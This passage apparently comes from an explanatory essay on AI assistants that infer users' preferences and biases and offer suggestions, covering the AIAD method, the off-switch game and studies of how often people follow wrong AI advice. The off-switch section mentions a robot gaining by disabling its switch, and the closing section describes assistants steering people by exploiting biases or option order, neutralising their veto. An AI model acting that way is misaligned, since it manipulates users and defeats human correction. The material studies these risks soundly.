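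Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with people, about 40 for each version. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions of these choices improved more over the conversation than those of GPT-4 alone. Information gain suits this task better than it suits booking an outing, because the aim was to predict preferences across many articles. OPEN had no rule for deciding whether another question was worth the person's time.

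The participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. Omar may likewise misjudge how much crowds matter to him. Instead of asking about crowds, his assistant could ask him to choose between the large museum and the park. That question is worth 1.84, almost as much as an accurate answer about crowds, even if he makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes when he chooses.

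## What if the assistant suggests and the person decides?

The assistant could suggest the large museum instead of asking Omar about crowds, and book the small one if he says no. The table shows the result if he judges the suggestion correctly.

| Candidate | Omar's reply | His reward | His reward if the assistant simply books the small museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.468) | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| B (0.063) | Either | 2 | 2 |
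| C (0.468) | No | 6 | 6 |
| Average | | 7.62 | 5.75 |

The suggestion is worth as much as an accurate answer about crowds, because both lead to the same outings. A correct yes gains Omar 4 points and a mistaken one loses him 26. As with the question about crowds, the suggestion therefore beats booking the small museum outright only if someone of type C would wrongly accept it less than about 15% of the time.

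### What a yes or a no reveals

Omar's reply is also evidence about his reward, equivalent to a choice between the two museums. The table again assumes a β of 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the suggestion | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| Chance that he says yes | 0.881 | 0.5 | Below 0.00001 |
| Probability after a yes | 0.93 | 0.07 | Below 0.00001 |
| Probability after a no | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

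After a refusal, the assistant should be much less willing to suggest the large museum again. Suggesting it again would be worthwhile only if someone of type C wrongly accepted less than 2% of the time.

But Omar may have refused because the large museum is across town and he never considers places far from home, even ones he would enjoy. An assistant that ignores this habit would wrongly conclude that he can't bear crowds.

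De Peuter and Kaski therefore infer the person's biases together with the reward, in a method they call AI-advised decision-making (AIAD). The person is working on a new problem, so the assistant has no earlier behaviour to learn from. It makes a suggestion at each step, watches what the person does and updates a joint posterior:

P(ω, θ | record) ∝ P(ω, θ) × Π P(action | state, suggestion, ω, θ)

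Here ω stands for the unknown parts of the reward and θ for the unknown biases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observing behaviour isn't always enough to distinguish the two, so the designer has to list the possible biases in advance.

### How the person responds

The formula needs a model of how people react to suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski assume that a person takes a suggestion only if they haven't thought of something better, which gives two steps:

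1. The person picks an action a of their own, with probability proportional to p(a) × exp(β₁ Q(a)). The factor p(a) allows for habits.
2. They compare it with the suggestion a′ and switch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ (Q(a′) − Q(a)))).

The Q-values are the person's own estimates, which may be wrong. The model represents some biases, such as optimism, by changing these estimates, and others by removing actions the person never considers.

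Suppose A is true, Omar is choosing among all three outings, and β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5. The table doesn't include the effort of choosing.

| What the assistant does | Large museum | Small museum | Park | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 9.40 |
| Suggests the large museum | 98.6% | 1.4% | Below 0.1% | 9.94 |
| Suggests the park | 85.1% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.22 |
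| Books the park | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

A good suggestion gains the person 0.54 points, and a bad one loses him 0.18. If the assistant acts on the same bad idea instead of suggesting it, he loses 7.40 points.

### Choosing what to suggest

An assistant that plans ahead has to consider how different people would react to each suggestion and what it would learn from their reactions. De Peuter and Kaski use a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each option by simulating many possible futures:

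1. The program draws one possible person, with a reward and a set of biases, from the posterior.
2. It tries a sequence of suggestions and simulates that person's response to each.
3. It scores the outcome by that person's reward and updates the average score of every suggestion it tried.
4. It repeats this with a newly drawn person each time, then makes the suggestion with the highest average.

The search stores what happens after each response separately. The simulated people who turn down the large museum are mostly of type C, so the program learns what to suggest after a refusal by trying suggestions mostly on people of that type. A suggestion that divides people clearly scores higher because the later suggestions can be better.

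The search takes a lot of computation. In the larger of two tests, the program ran 750,000 simulations to choose each suggestion, and one run took about ten hours of processor time.

### Planning a day out

In that test, a simulated person planned a day trip by choosing from 100 attractions. Each attraction had a location, an admission price, a visiting time and some of 20 possible topics. The person liked certain topics, disliked high prices and had at most 12 hours, including walking. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias, which made them consider only attractions within 500 metres of their current route.

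De Peuter and Kaski compared their method with an unassisted person and three forms of automation:

- IRL followed by automation watched the person plan for a while, inferred the reward and biases, and then planned the trip for the mean reward.
- Preference learning followed by automation did the same after asking the person to compare pairs of trips, which it chose by information gain.
- Partial automation acted by default but could hand single decisions back to the person.

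Over 75 runs, people had significantly better trips with suggestions than with any alternative from 18 interactions onwards. An interaction was an action by the person or an answer to a question. Suggestions were at a disadvantage at first because the trip started empty and only the person could add to it. A version of the assistant that could also edit the trip directly was significantly ahead from 8 interactions.

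In 50 more runs, nobody had the anchoring bias and the assistant knew this. Suggestions alone then pulled ahead after 9 interactions, and being able to edit the trip gave no significant advantage. Much of the benefit of direct editing had therefore come from adding attractions that biased people would have refused to consider.

### Managing a stockroom

In the other test, mistakes were harder to undo. In each of 50 periods, a simulated manager decided how much of three products to make without knowing the exact demand. Unsold stock cost money to store, and running out drove customers away. Each manager tended to overestimate or underestimate demand, by an amount the assistant had to infer. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs.

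| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Automation with the true reward known | 187.6 |
| Suggestions only | 185.5 |
| Suggestions and automation | 175.0 |
| IRL, then automation | 165.6 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| No assistance | 123.7 |

Suggestions alone did nearly as well as an assistant that already knew the reward, but the manager had to make all 50 decisions. If the manager was willing to make only a few, the best method was to automate from the start using only the prior. Combining suggestions with automation did best from 19 decisions onwards, until suggestions alone overtook it at 50.

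### Why did suggestions do better?

In the day-trip test, the assistant that made suggestions inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the automated methods did, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain the results. They attribute more of the advantage to the person's ability to ignore a bad suggestion, whereas an automated method's bad action takes effect. This protection mattered because the assistant's candidate rewards could not include every possible true reward. Late in the runs, all the methods were confident in rewards that were still noticeably wrong.

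Inferring the biases helped too. In the day-trip test, the assistant identified whether a person had the anchoring bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions. Versions that assumed everyone or no one had it did significantly worse after 11 interactions. In the stockroom, the total was 185.5 when the assistant inferred the managers' biases, 175.5 when it assumed they were unbiased, 179.9 when it assumed they were optimists and 173.3 when it assumed they were pessimists.

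These tests favoured suggestions because the simulated day-trippers were much better at judging a suggestion than at finding a good action themselves (β₂ was ten times β₁). Someone who would pick the better of two options 73% of the time unaided would switch to it more than 99.99% of the time if the assistant suggested it. The simulated people also followed the same two-step model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

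### When is a veto worth having?

Whether an assistant should let a person overrule it depends on how unsure it is and how well the person judges, as Benavoli and colleagues found. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, had already worked out this trade-off for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action that the person may stop. Switching off is worth 0 and the action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The gain from waiting is

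Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. For Omar, the proposed action is the large museum and the small museum takes the place of switching off. U is then 4 under A, 0 under B and −26 under C. If he judges correctly, Δ is 0.468 × 4 = 1.87, the same gain as in the first table.

If the person is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, for the same reason that an accurate answer cannot hurt when asking carries no penalty. Δ is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. But if the robot is certain of U, any chance of a human mistake makes waiting worse. For example, an assistant that is certain of A would lose 0.48 points on average by giving Omar a veto, since he would wrongly refuse 12% of the time.

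Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as it gets better. The first term is the benefit of having a person who responds to how good the action is. A correction is any reply that overrides what the robot would have done alone, and the second term is the loss those corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U, as when lightning cuts the power. If the person's replies are unrelated to U, the slope is zero and the robot never gains by waiting.

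Suppose an assistant expects a change of plan to gain someone 2 points on average. The person usually judges correctly but sometimes answers yes or no at random, with equal probability.

| Standard deviation of the assistant's belief | Gain from a veto if the person always judges correctly | Share of random replies that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 14% |
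| 5 | 1.15 | 54% |

An assistant should therefore accept a veto even from someone quite unreliable when it is unsure, but only from someone who almost never errs when it is confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

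In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

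### A recommending robot with real people

The off-switch game has only one round, but an assistant usually makes many suggestions. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments in which a robot learned from people's responses over 40 rounds. Participants played a video game in which they controlled a soldier searching buildings for gunmen. Before each building, the robot recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which meant losing health if a gunman was inside. The robot kept a posterior over how much the participant valued health compared with time.

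Its model of the participant included trust. Let t be the person's trust in the robot, between 0 and 1, and q the probability that they would choose the recommended action unaided. Then

chance of accepting = t + (1 − t) × q

chance of refusing = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

The factor 1 − t in the second line is the same under every candidate reward, so it cancels out of the posterior. A refusal is therefore equally informative at any level of trust below 1. An acceptance becomes less informative as trust grows, because someone who trusts the robot completely accepts every suggestion.

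If Omar's trust were 0.8, his refusal of the large museum would still raise the probability of C to 0.84, but his acceptance would raise the probability of A only from 0.468 to 0.51, not to 0.93. An assistant that ignored his trust could treat one careless yes as proof that he doesn't mind crowds, and book the large museum from then on.

The researchers compared three robots. The first assumed that participants shared its own fixed weights for health and time. The second learned each participant's weights but used them only to predict responses. The third, the adaptive robot, also used the learned weights to choose its recommendations.

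| Uniform prior, 24 participants | Fixed weights | Learns weights only to predict | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Team performance, out of 100 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The adaptive robot's differences from the other two were statistically significant for trust and acceptance but not for performance. For 30 other participants, the robots started from a prior based on earlier players' choices. In this group, trust and acceptance were about the same for all three robots, but people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future than on the one with fixed weights. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive robot had little left to learn, and that even small adjustments may have made it less predictable. All 54 participants were students at one university, so a prior based on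 similar players may have fitted them unusually well.

### Do people refuse bad advice?

Suggestions are safer than actions only if people turn down the bad ones. Recent experiments show that they often don't.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten data sets covering over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's advice, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. The 20% is above Omar's threshold of 15%, which assumes that someone of type A always accepts. If they accept only 34% of the time, the threshold falls to about 5%. At these rates, suggesting the large museum would be worth 3.95 points, compared with 5.75 for booking the small one.

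In other experiments, people accepted wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot whose answers were sometimes confident but wrong.

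| Study | Conditions | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Overall advice only | 68% | 56% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate advice from photos and specifications, with explanations | 77% | 65% |
| Shaw and Nave | First experiment | 93% | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave | Third experiment, with payment for correct answers and immediate feedback | 92% | 58% |

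These figures aren't directly comparable with Berger and colleagues' because they include people who would have given the same answer without advice. Shaw and Nave's figures also cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. But the chatbot's wrong answers clearly made people less accurate. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to one solved only 32% of the puzzles it answered incorrectly. Access also made people more confident overall.

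More detail about the advice did not help people tell good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues found that showing the separate assessments made people more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice. Explanations increased the use of correct advice and had no detectable effect on the use of wrong advice. Payment and feedback worked better, raising the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42% in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Omar also gets feedback, but only after spending an afternoon in a crowd.

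An assistant could also have the person judge part of the problem without seeing a recommendation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers greatly improved their accuracy when the model was right, but gave no meaningful improvement when it was wrong. Giving people smaller subtasks, with the model's answers hidden, avoided this uneven effect. But when the model was right, it left people 25 percentage points less accurate than showing them the answers did, and when the model was wrong, accuracy was not significantly different. Similarly, the assistant could ask Omar whether crowds bother him before it mentions any museum.

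The tasks in these studies had correct answers that many participants didn't know. Omar is a better judge of his own tastes, and if he hates crowds, he would probably notice a mistake that loses him 26 points. The risk is greater if he doesn't know the large museum is crowded, so the assistant should say so when it makes the suggestion.

Evidence on personal decisions is less direct. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. After a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about matters such as their health or career, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. The results suggest that many people act on an assistant's advice about their own lives, but they don't show how often people would have rejected bad advice.

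### Could the assistant steer the person?

An assistant that can predict which suggestions someone will accept can also use those predictions to influence that person. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an accurate model of a person could help an assistant weaken the person's control, for example by exploiting their biases.

A mild form of this occurred in the paper's day-trip test. The version of the assistant that could edit the trip added some attractions before it made its first suggestion. This lengthened the route, so more attractions lay within 500 metres of it, and people with the anchoring bias were significantly more likely to accept the first suggestion. The assistant had changed the situation so that the bias no longer led to a refusal.

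This helped in the simulation because the 500-metre rule really was a bias. But a real person might refuse distant attractions because walking hurts. If the assistant mistakes that preference for a bias, it will work around a refusal it should have respected.

The assistant can have this effect without editing the plan. If Omar accepts whatever the app lists first, the assistant decides his outing by choosing the order. Listing the large museum first then amounts to booking it, which is worth −4.56 on average. In the off-switch game, his replies would have a slope of zero and his veto would be worthless. An assistant with the right reward might still serve him well, but he could no longer prevent its mistakes.

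*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people defer more to an assistant that knows more about them. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had a profile of them based on a survey, and the rest used one with no personal information. All participants then had to find unusual uses for a household object, and the AI suggested both plausible and impossible ones. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions.

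People who had used the model with a memory did accept slightly more of the plausible ideas, but that analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The models had no instructions to exploit anyone's biases, so the trial measured a side effect of personalisation. An assistant that plans its suggestions around a person's predicted reactions could have a much stronger influence.
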